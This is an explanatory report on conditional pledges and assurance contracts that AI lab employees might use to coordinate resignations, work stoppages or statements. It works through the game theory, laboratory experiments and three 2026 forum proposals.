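# Conditional pledges and assurance contracts for AI lab employees

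## What a conditional pledge is and what has been proposed for AI labs

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Employees of an AI company might promise to resign, refuse some kind of work or speak out publicly if enough colleagues promise the same, or if the company does something they have agreed to treat as unacceptable. The idea comes from the assurance contract, an agreement under which nobody has to act or pay unless a set number of people join. Writers on AI risk have sketched several such pledges for the staff of leading AI companies, but none has come into use.

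An Anthropic employee who took part in an online discussion in 2025 resembles the person these writers have in mind. The employee worked on making models more capable, but thought the world's approach to AI development was reckless and would have welcomed a moratorium of several decades. The employee would probably have quit if large fractions of staff at other labs had felt the same way, but believed they did not and stayed. The employee judged the work good on balance because it gave Anthropic in particular more influence.

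### Why one researcher does not stop alone

Suppose a slowdown happens only if M researchers stop work. Each researcher values the slowdown at V and loses C in pay and career prospects by stopping, where V is larger than C. Each researcher's outcome then depends on how many others stop.

| Others who stop | Result of stopping | Result of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than M − 1 | −C | 0 |
| Exactly M − 1 | V − C | 0 |
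| M or more | V − C | V |

The top row shows the coordination problem. A researcher who expects few others to stop would lose C and change nothing, so staying is the sensible choice. If everyone reasons this way, everyone stays, although all of them would be better off if M of them stopped. The bottom row shows free riding. Once enough others have stopped, the researcher can enjoy the slowdown and keep the salary. Stopping is the better choice only in the middle row, where the researcher's decision determines whether the total reaches M. In a pledge, such a person is a pivotal signer, because the total would fall short without them.

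Making the pledge conditional removes the loss in the top row, because signers keep working if their colleagues don't join. It doesn't change the bottom row, so someone who expects the pledge to succeed without them can still decline to sign.

The model is crude, since a lab that loses thirty people may slow a little even if it would take three hundred departures to halt a training run. V also varies widely between people. For a researcher who thinks the work does good, V is zero or less however many others sign.

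Even researchers who would all gain from stopping together may not know this about each other. Widespread private worry does not give them common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a fact and knows that everyone else knows it. In the same 2025 discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind said it would be a shock if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, publicly called for every lab to be shut down, including their own. This was a guess, and no one had better evidence at the time.

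### Letters, resignations and conditional promises

An open letter is the easiest way to count supporters instead of guessing how many there are. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed, went further than the letter in remarks quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026): "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

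The letter does not commit its signatories to any action. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary that praises it, attributes its reach to this kind of restraint. The drafters distinguished preparing for a slowdown from calling for one now, and wrote of "pacing" where earlier campaigns had written of a pause or a shutdown. People could therefore sign even if they thought the evidence did not yet justify a slowdown. So the large number of signatures does not refute the DeepMind researcher's guess about a much stronger demand, and it gives little idea of how many signatories would give up a month's pay.

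An unconditional pledge, at the other extreme, is a promise to act whatever colleagues do. Its best-known form in 2026 is SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) defines this as immediately leaving your job at a frontier company that you believe is recklessly building a technology that could end the world, then explaining your concerns to the world's media and governments. Scott Alexander had argued against making this the main strategy. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

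Jacob Coxon did roughly what SURA asks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, published a long statement, and urged other lab researchers to use the moment to call for different conditions. Two senior Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of his warning while still employed there. A public resignation can evidently win colleagues' agreement without leading them to resign, and a conditional pledge is an attempt to turn that agreement into a commitment.

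A conditional promise is not always easier to obtain than an unconditional one. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company that promises to pause if its rivals do must later act on ambiguous evidence about what those rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do. Irving prefers a limited pause that one company begins alone and ends if nobody follows. For employees, the difficulty depends on the condition. They would have little to interpret if it were a verified count of signatures, but a great deal if it were whether their employer had behaved unacceptably.

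The proposals for AI labs use two kinds of condition. A threshold is the number or share of signers needed before the pledge takes effect, where a signer is anyone who has made the pledge, publicly or not. A red line is a stated act or event at a lab that signers have agreed in advance to respond to. The trigger is the full condition, whatever it consists of, and the pledged action is what signers must do once it is met.

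A pledge triggered only by a threshold number of signatures protects signers from acting alone, but they must act as soon as enough people have signed, even if nothing at the lab has changed. That suits people who think work should stop today. A pledge triggered by the lab crossing a red line suits people who would stop only if things got worse, but without a threshold, a signer may find that only four others signed and that the five of them are now expected to resign. A pledge can combine the two conditions, so that signers must act only if, say, 200 people at the lab have signed and the lab then crosses the line. A pledge with both conditions takes effect less often than a pledge with only one.

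### What a signer puts at risk

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. One of the proposals below lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

AI lab researchers are among the best-paid employees anywhere. Fortune (2026) attributed departures from the start-up Thinking Machines partly to pay, because young labs cannot afford to give many people cash packages in the high six or seven figures. Meta had reportedly offered some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and in a few cases billions.

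Much of a researcher's wealth may also be in unvested equity, meaning shares or options that an employee earns only by staying for a set period and forfeits by resigning sooner. Under paperwork OpenAI once used, departing employees who did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days also lost units that had already vested. The sums have grown with the companies. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

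Many researchers also risk losing the right to remain in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa needs a sponsoring employer and has 60 days after losing the job to find another. About two thirds of the top AI talent in the country was educated abroad, mostly in China and India. That figure overstates the share of visa holders, because some have become citizens or permanent residents.

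### The $500 contract

The earliest of three written proposals appeared as a comment in a forum debate over whether the leading AI companies should shut down. The commenter gave two possible reasons why they had not. Most people at the companies might not agree that everyone would be better off if all the labs closed, or most might agree but have failed to solve the collective action problem. For the second case, the commenter suggested a dominant assurance contract, an assurance contract that also pays signers a bonus if too few people join.

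The proposal was to offer a contract to the engineers at specific major labs. If at least 90% of the engineers at each lab signed by the end of 2024, everyone who had signed would quit. Otherwise, each signer would receive $500 at the end of the year. The bonus is meant to make signing attractive even to engineers who expect the effort to fail. The commenter also suggested a version for company leaders, in the form of an investment round that would strengthen safety-minded organisations if too few signed.

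The sharpest objection came in the comment itself, which described why coordination fails. In this account, Meta's engineers do not worry much about safety and will never sign. DeepMind's engineers think their own lab is more responsible than Meta and feel it would be wrong to quit and leave the field to Meta. OpenAI's engineers think the same about Meta and DeepMind, and Anthropic's engineers think the same about all three.

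Applying the threshold to each lab separately resolves most of this chain. An Anthropic engineer who signs does not give OpenAI the lead, because nobody quits unless OpenAI's engineers quit too. The first link remains a problem. If Meta is on the list and more than a tenth of its engineers are unworried, the contract fails and the organiser pays out. Taking Meta off the list brings back the fear of leaving the field to Meta. The commenter also questioned the focus on a few famous labs, since many researchers at the large machine-learning conferences work elsewhere.

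The suggestion does not cover who would fund the bonuses, how the organiser would confirm that a signer was an engineer at a listed lab, or what would happen to a signer who stayed in the job after the threshold was reached.

### N employees, K months

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, is the most detailed of the three. Its author took inspiration from synthetic biologists who voluntarily stopped working towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

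The pledge is one sentence that leaves two numbers, N and K, blank. If at least N employees from each of the frontier labs internationally sign, the signer agrees to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months. The author interprets "walk away" broadly, so a signer could take holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety work. Signers do not promise to resign, although the author concedes that someone who walks away against a manager's wishes may be dismissed.

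The author would wait to set N and K until after a survey asking lab employees whether they could accept any version of the pledge and, if not, why not. Because the survey would collect sensitive views that might harm respondents' jobs, the author expects it to need approval from an institutional review board, the ethics committee that reviews research on human subjects in the United States, and therefore a university or similar body as a partner.

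If the survey found enough support, the organisers would build a secure website where signers would give their real names and prove where they worked. The site would act as the escrow agent, the party that holds names (or, in other schemes, money) until the trigger is met, and would publish the names only then. Until that point, it would show a running total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". Signers could see from the totals when the trigger was near, and outsiders could see how many people were prepared to make a real sacrifice, which no open letter shows. Signers could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and would be expected to do so on leaving the lab.

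The author expects some benefit even if the pledge fails. If few researchers signed, or the pledge never took effect, governments would have evidence that the industry will not restrain itself. This is the weakest part of the case, because the totals would be public by design, and a politician could as easily read a low total as proof that the people who know the technology best are not very worried.

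One commenter described a worst case in which progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers, so a walkout would achieve little. The commenter also wanted the pledge to commit signers to safety work, particularly keeping models' reasoning readable. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the commenter estimated that the least trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to take part. The author replied that people generally thought labs still needed their researchers, agreed that a walkout might not matter for much longer, and noted that Meta and xAI were already on the list.

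The pledge requires N signers from each of the seven labs, so a shortfall at any one lab would keep it from taking effect at all of them. Two of the seven are Chinese companies, whose employees may face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. The author asked readers whether a version without the Chinese companies would be worth having.

### Resignation at a red line

A LessWrong post from later in 2026 starts with a different researcher, who joined a lab because of its safety commitments and told the new boss which broken promises would be grounds for leaving. The company then broke those promises. Threatening to quit alone would not sway the company, but staying and promising to quit next time would make the next threat less believable.

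The post's author considered a trade union but saw legal obstacles in the United States, where employers need not bargain over business strategy and the law generally doesn't protect supervisors. The author instead proposed that employees agree to resign if their employer crossed certain red lines. Many employees would sign the same text, which the employer could read, because hundreds of slightly different personal promises would carry less weight. A third party could keep the names confidential and tell the employer only how many people had signed. The third party might also serve as adjudicator, deciding whether a red line has been crossed, though the author suspected that this would only shift the problem to someone else.

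The post doesn't specify any red lines. Its author wanted events serious enough that people would give up millions of dollars in unvested equity over them, yet early enough for a mass resignation to still matter, and admitted not knowing which events would qualify. The author also recognised that the employer's best response would be to study the pledge and find ways to continue without technically crossing a line. The post suggests that non-profits, which are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas, could stand ready to hire signers who are on visas. The jobs would have to be genuine, and a non-profit might have to hire dozens of people in one week.

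This proposal drew the liveliest discussion. One reader became less convinced that organising lab employees was worthwhile, because unvested options made the incentives so bad. Someone replied that the outlook was indeed poor, and that resigning destroys whatever bargaining power a person had. Another commenter thought the author had given up on unions too soon, because collective agreements already cover unfair dismissal, immigration and vesting, unions keep strike funds, and leading a team does not by itself make someone a supervisor. The labour lawyer Matt Bruenig made a longer case on social media and persuaded the author that a union might be possible after all. Commenters also disputed whether collective bargaining is a form of price-fixing, and one leaned tentatively towards the view that the government should ban unions just as it bans price-fixing.

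### The terms compared

| | $500 contract | N employees, K months | Red-line agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Enough signatures by the end of 2024 | Enough signatures, no deadline | The employer crosses a red line |
| **Threshold** | 90% of engineers at each listed lab | N employees at each of about seven labs | None, though the author hopes for many signers |
| **Pledged action** | Quit | Leave capability work for at least K months | Resign |
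| **Secrecy** | Not specified | Names secret until the trigger, totals public | Names can stay secret, employer learns the total |
| **Enforcement** | None on signers | None, apart from publication of names | None, apart from the signer's reputation if names are known |

The bottom row is the emptiest because all three proposals focus on getting people to sign, and none describes a penalty for a signer who keeps working after the trigger is met. Under the May 2026 proposal, a signer could even watch the totals rise and withdraw the day before the trigger is met. Follow-through, the share of signers who do what they pledged once the trigger is met, would depend almost entirely on conscience and on what colleagues might think.

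The proposals also differ in who could sign them honestly. Signers of the $500 contract agree to leave their careers permanently based only on the number of people who sign, so they must already believe that their lab should close. A pause of K months is a smaller commitment, and a researcher who returns to work afterwards keeps some influence. People who approve of what their lab is doing now can sign the red-line agreement, which probably gives it the largest pool of possible signers, but each of them risks quitting with very few others.

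None of the three authors launched a pledge. No $500 contract had been offered by the end of 2024, and the person who wrote the May 2026 proposal said from the start that someone else would have to lead it. One reader of the red-line post asked its author whether the organising had begun.

In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt inside OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind employees in Britain moved to unionise in May, after Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, a deal that more than 600 Google employees opposed in an open letter, according to Fortune (2026). These campaigns used letters, resignations and union votes. By early December 2026, no public campaign at a frontier lab had asked staff to promise to stop work if enough colleagues promised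 the same.

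## How assurance contracts work and when signing pays

Whether an employee gains by signing a conditional pledge depends on how many colleagues sign. Let k be the threshold, b the value of success to an employee, and c what the employee loses by carrying out the pledged action. A signer may also suffer if the pledge fails, for example because a manager finds out about the signature. Let s be the expected loss from this. Some organisers offer a bonus, r, to everyone who signed a failed pledge.

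| Colleagues who sign | Effect of one more signature | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than k − 1 | None, the pledge fails anyway | r − s |
| Exactly k − 1 | The pledge succeeds instead of failing | b − c |
| k or more | None, the pledge succeeds anyway | −c |

The employee doesn't know which row will apply, and so has to weight each gain by its probability. Added together, the weighted gains give a rule. Signing is the better choice if this sum is positive:

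P(exactly k − 1 others sign) × b − P(at least k − 1 others sign) × c + P(fewer than k − 1 others sign) × (r − s)

The value of success counts only in the middle row, so the first part is that value multiplied by the chance of being the pivotal signer. The second part is the expected cost of having to act, which a signer bears whenever the pledge succeeds, even if it would have succeeded without them. The last part is the bonus minus the risk cost, multiplied by the chance of failure.

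Suppose a slowdown is worth $3 million to an employee, quitting would cost them $1 million, and signing carries no bonus or risk. The employee sees a 10% chance of being pivotal, a 30% chance that enough others will sign anyway, and a 60% chance that the pledge will fail. Signing has an expected benefit of $300,000, from the 10% chance of being pivotal, and an expected cost of $400,000, from the 40% chance of having to quit. The employee does better by not signing, even though they would pay $1 million for the slowdown.

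### Fear of acting alone and free riding

A slowdown is what economists call a public good, because people who did nothing to bring it about also benefit. According to Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Paul Samuelson concluded in 1954 that no decentralised pricing system could supply the right amount of such a good, because each person gains by understating what it is worth to them.

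*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) distinguishes free riding from the fear of acting alone, using the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. If the dike is too low, each resident who helped build it loses 100 units of effort. If it reaches six feet, residents who helped end up with 900 units each, and a resident who stayed at home while the others built it ends up with 950.

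| Arrangement | Gain from helping if the others don't | Gain from helping if the others do |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | −100 | −50 |
| Work starts only if enough people come | 0 | −50 |
| Work starts only if everyone comes | 0 | +900 |

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) call people who lose a contribution to a failed effort "suckered". The second arrangement, a plain assurance contract, prevents that loss but still allows free riding.

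Only the third arrangement deals with free riding, because every resident is pivotal and the town floods if anyone stays home. That also makes it very fragile. A resident who expects someone else to refuse has no reason to turn up, and does better by staying home if walking to the town hall takes any effort. The work then fails, as the resident expected. The same can happen to a pledge whenever s is above zero.

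When fewer than all must sign, whether a signature is pivotal depends on chance. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* calculates that chance for a group whose members are each as likely to sign as not and whose threshold is half the group. The chance of landing exactly on the threshold is about 8% in a group of 100 and 4% in a group of 400, because it falls with the square root of the group's size. For signing to be worthwhile, an employee with 100 such colleagues who needs 50 of them to sign would have to value success at nearly 7 times what they would lose by acting. With 400 colleagues and 200 needed, the figure is about 13 times. These cases are favourable because the threshold equals the number of signatures the employee expects. If everyone expects the count to fall far short of the threshold or pass it easily, hardly anyone is pivotal.

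Small groups can get round this by talking. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, by van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, reports experiments in which a group received a shared payment only if enough members contributed. Groups that were allowed to talk designated exactly as many contributors as they needed, so the payment depended on each of them. A research team of twelve could do the same, but several thousand employees who don't know who else is interested could not.

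### Giving the money back

Long before anyone proposed assurance contracts for AI labs, fundraisers used a version in which they return the money if donations fall short. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) studies neighbours who may each offer any amount towards a streetlight. If the offers cover the cost, the collector buys the light, and otherwise everyone gets a refund.

Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. If both offer 0.5, neither can gain by changing their offer. The same is true if both offer nothing, because one of them would have to pay the full 1 for something worth 0.6. So refunds alone don't rule out failure. Bagnoli and Lipman argue that sensible neighbours would still avoid it. Offering more than 0.6 is never better than offering a smaller sum, so each neighbour can rule out such an offer from the other. An offer below 0.4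 can then never complete the total, so a neighbour loses nothing by raising it. That leaves only offers of at least 0.4 that add up to 1. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that the same reasoning works for any number of people, provided the light is worth more to them together than it costs.

The proof assumes that each neighbour knows what the light is worth to all the others. Bagnoli and Lipman call this a very strong assumption and expect too little funding without it. It is far from true of AI labs, where even insiders have had to guess at their colleagues' views. Neighbours can also adjust their offers until the total exactly covers the cost of the light, so that every contributor is pivotal. Employees who pledge to quit can't make the same adjustment, because a person can't partly resign.

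Their result also fails when smaller contributions buy a smaller amount of the good. If the town could buy one light or two, someone who had paid for both might take back enough money to lose only the second. A walkout is somewhat like this, since a few departures may slow a lab a little. A pledge sets an artificial threshold. If it requires 200 signatures, 199 produce no departures, so the last signer has far more influence than one person's resignation normally would.

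*The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports an experiment in which a university asked 3,000 households for donations. Promising refunds raised contributions. Contributions also rose nearly sixfold when seed money, which donors had committed before the appeal, increased from 10% to 67% of the target.

### Tabarrok's bonus

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a payment to the refund. It works in four steps:

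1. An organiser offers the same contract to N people, stating a threshold K, a payment S and a bonus F.
2. Each person accepts or rejects it.
3. If fewer than K accept, the organiser pays F to everyone who accepted.
4. If K or more accept, each of them pays S, and the organiser produces a public good worth V to every one of the N people.

For a pledge, V is b, S is c and F is r. Tabarrok leaves out the risk cost s but notes that the bonus must exceed any cost of agreeing.

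*Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017) includes a numerical example by Tabarrok. Ten people each value a public good at $100, and it costs $800 to produce. The organiser will produce it only if all ten agree to pay $80 each. If anyone refuses, the organiser gives $5 to each person who agreed. Accepting therefore earns a person $5 if someone else refuses, and $20 if the other nine accept, because they pay $80 for something they value at $100. Accepting is the best choice whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy and gives the dominant assurance contract its name. Because even people who expect the contract to fail have a reason to sign, pessimism is no longer self-fulfilling.

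If everyone reasons this way, the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares the bonus to a guarantee on bank deposits, which prevents bank runs and so never has to pay out.

The argument depends on all ten being required. If eight were enough, someone who expected eight others to accept would do better by refusing, because they would get the good for free. Tabarrok shows that the contract should still succeed as long as V is greater than S, with exactly K people accepting and the rest free riding, but the theory doesn't predict which K people will accept. With 1,000 engineers and a threshold of 900, any 100 could be the free riders, and every engineer would prefer to be among them.

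If V is less than S, the contract is predicted to fail, with exactly K − 1 people accepting and the organiser paying all of them. This is the ideal outcome for someone who would lose more by quitting than they would gain from a slowdown.

The contract also works less well when people's valuations are private. Tabarrok works through a case in which each person's valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The organiser does best with a threshold of about half the group, and the contract then succeeds about half the time. In a large group, this requires a bonus roughly as large as the payment. The contract does much better if valuations cluster closely around an average, because the organiser can then require everyone to sign. Lab employees' valuations are unlikely to cluster, because some employees think the work is reckless and others think it is the best thing they could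 be doing.

*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* also corrects Tabarrok on how much such a contract can raise. The organiser's expected profit in this case grows with the square root of the number of people, not in proportion to it as Tabarrok concluded, so four times as many people bring in only twice as much money. This is because the revenue comes from people's chance of being pivotal, which shrinks as the group grows. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) finds a related limit even for a well-designed organisation. As a group grows very large, its chance of success approaches either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required fraction of members falls, and a fixed requirement of 90% doesn't fall at all.

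### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first laboratory test of refund bonuses, with each person's bonus proportional to what they had offered. Participants responded to the bonuses broadly as the theory predicts but also made systematic errors.

A later experiment came closer to real crowdfunding. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put students at Purdue University into groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own figure. The group had two minutes to reach the target. Students could contribute as often as they liked and watch the total rise, but could not withdraw. If the total fell short, they got their money back, and in some versions they also got a bonus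 of 20% of their contributions.

| | No bonus | 20% bonus at any time | 20% bonus in the first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Projects funded** | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| **Average shortfall when a project failed** | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| **Average bonus cost per project** | None | 21 | 13 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The early bonus was clearly cheaper. When the bonus was available throughout, students tended to hold back and then rush to contribute in the last few seconds, sometimes too late. Without any bonus, projects that started slowly usually failed, apparently because students stopped contributing when they saw little cooperation from others. A pledge organiser might therefore do better to reward only the first signers rather than everyone.

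The size of the bonus also mattered. With an early bonus of 10%, contributors funded 49% of projects, which was not reliably better than with no bonus. In Cason and colleagues' tests of fixed bonuses, contributors funded 63% of projects with a payment of 6 for contributing at least 30, and 50% with a payment of 3.

Refund bonuses worked in the experiments, as Tabarrok wrote on Marginal Revolution in August 2026, but the sums were small. Fifty experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, so a typical contribution of about 30 experimental dollars came to 60 cents, and the bonus on it to 12 cents. Every project was worth more to its group than it cost, and no project's existence made any student worse off. The software also collected the money as soon as a project succeeded, so nobody had the chance to back out. A pledge to quit has none of these advantages. At the rate that worked in the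 laboratory, the bonus on a $1 million sacrifice would be $200,000.

### What $500 buys

The contract proposed for AI engineers offered signers $500 if too few people signed. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million by quitting, faces no other risk from signing, and has a signature that would almost never decide the outcome. If q is the probability that enough others sign for the contract to succeed, signing has an expected gain of (1 − q) × $500 and an expected cost of q × $1,000,000. The gain is larger only if q is below 500 / 1,000,500, which is about 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000.

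Even that is optimistic, because it sets s at zero. If there is a 1 in 200 chance that a leaked signature costs the engineer $100,000 in later pay, the expected loss is about $500, which cancels out the bonus.

A sponsor could offer more. The table shows the smallest bonus that would attract this engineer, and what the sponsor would owe if 899 engineers at a lab signed a contract that needed 900.

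| Engineer's estimate of the chance of success | Smallest bonus that makes signing pay | Sponsor's bill for 899 signers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $500 | $450,000 |
| 1% | $10,100 | $9.1 million |
| 10% | $111,000 | $100 million |
| 50% | $1 million | $899 million |

A near miss costs the sponsor the most, and by Tabarrok's analysis, self-interested engineers should aim for one. In practice they couldn't stop at exactly 899, and the fear of becoming the 900th signer would keep many away. The sponsor's bill grows with the number of labs. If the contract covered four labs with 1,000 engineers each, everyone at three of them might sign while the fourth stopped at 899. The sponsor would then owe 3,899 people $500 each, nearly $2 million. The sponsor would have to set this money aside in advance, because Tabarrok's argument assumes that people can count on receiving it.

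The engineers most attracted by $500 may not be the ones an organiser wants. They include people who are sure the contract will fail, people who were about to leave anyway, for whom c is close to zero, and people who would take the money if the contract failed but stay in their jobs if it succeeded. Signatures collected with a bonus would therefore be weaker evidence of how many people were willing to quit than the same number collected without one.

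Offering a bonus may still help by showing that the sponsor is confident. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) show in *Signaling Quality* that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer refund bonuses, because they are less likely to have to pay them, and that investors take the offer as a good sign. With the $500 contract, however, making success seem more likely would also make it less worthwhile to sign for the money.

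### Signers who want the pledge to succeed

These figures depend heavily on how much the signer cares about the outcome, because b can vary between people by a factor of hundreds. Suppose an engineer believes that a walkout would lower everyone's risk of dying from an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. If the engineer considers only their own survival and would pay $100,000 for that reduction, b is a tenth of the cost of quitting, so they wouldn't quit even if they were certain to be the pivotal signer.

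Now suppose the engineer also cares about the other eight billion people. On average, the walkout would save 80 million of them. If the engineer would give up just one dollar for each life, b is $80 million. With a 1% chance of being pivotal, the expected benefit of signing is $800,000. If the pledge has an even chance of success, the expected cost is $500,000, so signing pays. The $500 doesn't change the engineer's decision in either case.

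Other people would sign because they couldn't respect themselves otherwise. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) models people who choose which side to support in public. They weigh what others will think of them against the discomfort of hiding what they believe, and ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is too small to matter. For a signer like this, the first part of the formula is zero, and the satisfaction of having signed takes its place. If quitting costs $1 million, that satisfaction must be worth at least $10,000 when the pledge has a 1% chance of success, and at least $500,000 when the chance is 50%. A sense of integrity may therefore be enough to make people sign early, when success looks unlikely, but not when the total nears the threshold.

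By contrast, a sense of fairness makes people more reluctant to free ride as success becomes more likely. Tabarrok imagines a town where nobody would knowingly leave the work to others, but nobody knows that the others feel the same. Everyone stays home for fear of wasting their effort, and a plain assurance contract is enough to get them to take part. In a lab, this would apply to employees who would find it harder to watch hundreds of colleagues leave than to leave with them. If success is also worth more to them than what they would give up by quitting, and signing carries no risk, they lose nothing by signing and need no bonus.

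### How one missing person can stop a movement

So far, each employee has made a single estimate of what colleagues will do, but when actions are public, people can first see what others do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes each person by the number of others who must act before that person will. This personal threshold differs from the threshold written into a pledge. Granovetter applied the idea to strikes, among other things, because being one of only a few strikers is risky. Unlike free riders, the people in this model want to join once enough others have.

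Suppose each researcher on a team of ten will leave once a certain number of colleagues have left, and these thresholds run from 0 for the first researcher to 9 for the last. The first leaves alone, the second follows because one person has left, the third follows because two have, and eventually all ten are gone. A small change to the team can have a large effect. If the second researcher's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first would leave.

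| Team | Personal thresholds | Walk out without a pledge | Walk out with a pledge that needs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 10 |
| One person is slightly more cautious | 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 10 |
| That person has left the team | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 3 |

In the second team, the walkout stops after three people because nobody is willing to be the fourth. A conditional pledge lets the two researchers with personal thresholds of 4 sign together with the first three, since each of the five knows that four others will act. Once those five have walked out, the rest follow one at a time. In the third team, only four people would sign a pledge that needs five. Raising the required number doesn't help, because the pledge would always be one signer short. A pledge therefore helps people who are waiting for each other only if enough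 of them are willing to act together.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with personal thresholds from 0 to 99, all of whom end up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. An observer would conclude that the first crowd was full of radicals and the second was peaceful, although the two are almost identical. For the same reason, the lack of a walkout at any AI lab is weak evidence about how many employees would join one.

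Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, repeated Granovetter's analysis with a little randomness, so that people sometimes act before their threshold is met or hold back after it. The outcome depended much less on any single person, because somebody usually acted early enough to keep others joining. Randomness could even start a movement in a group with too few people willing to go first, and its effects were stronger in larger groups. A lab with thousands of employees is therefore less likely than a team of ten to stall because one particular person doesn't act.

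People may also hide their views until it is safe to share them. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted in early 1978 that the Shah would be overthrown. Many Iranians who disliked the regime had kept quiet while the opposition looked weak. As the opposition grew, joining it became safer and staying loyal to the regime became less rewarding, so more people joined.

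At a lab, this would mean s falls as the number of known signers rises. Someone who signs a pledge with nine others may worry about their next promotion, but would have much less to fear as one of a thousand. Early signers face the highest risk, which the May 2026 proposal would lower by hiding names until the trigger is met. Kuran's theory gives no reason to expect that many employees would sign, though, because those who are content with their lab's work are also quiet. Until employees have a safe way to say what they would do, nobody can tell the content ones from those who would sign if enough others did.

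## Choosing the action: quitting, refusing projects or speaking out

In the examples so far, the cost of acting was fixed, usually at $1 million, but it depends on what signers promise to do. The employee who saw a 10% chance of being the pivotal signer and a 30% chance that enough others would sign anyway was better off not joining a mass resignation, even though its success was worth $3 million to them. If the pledge is instead to stop work for three months without pay, which costs them $250,000, the expected cost of signing falls from $400,000 to $100,000. Signing is then worthwhile if a successful stoppage is worth more than $1 million to them, compared with $4 million for a mass resignation.

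Signers could promise to resign, stop work for a fixed period, refuse named projects or make a joint public statement.

| | Resign | Stop for a fixed period | Refuse named projects | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the signer** | Job, unvested equity, sometimes a visa | Lost pay, possibly the job | Conflict with managers, possibly a transfer or dismissal | Usually small, but managers may hold it against them |
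| **Harm to the lab's plans** | Large if the leavers are hard to replace | A delay, which the lab may partly make up | Large for one project if few others can do the work | Indirect, through customers, recruits and governments |
| **Reversibility** | Low | High | High | Signers can't take back the words but keep their jobs |
| **Visibility** | High if many leave or one leaver attracts attention | High if many stop | Low unless someone tells the press | High if the names are well known or numerous |
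| **Leverage afterwards** | Almost none inside the lab | They can stop again | They can refuse again | They can still do any of the other three |

### Leaving one at a time

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew more attention than any earlier resignation like it. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, announced it in seven posts on X. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Five days later, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the total at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received. Someone planning to resign could not count on similar attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that other people had already given much the same warning.

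Coxon gave up money to leave. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' equity starts to vest after six, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he left because he expected the pressure to race would make labs cut corners. A red-line pledge might not have applied to him, since he was reacting to where the company was heading rather than to a broken promise.

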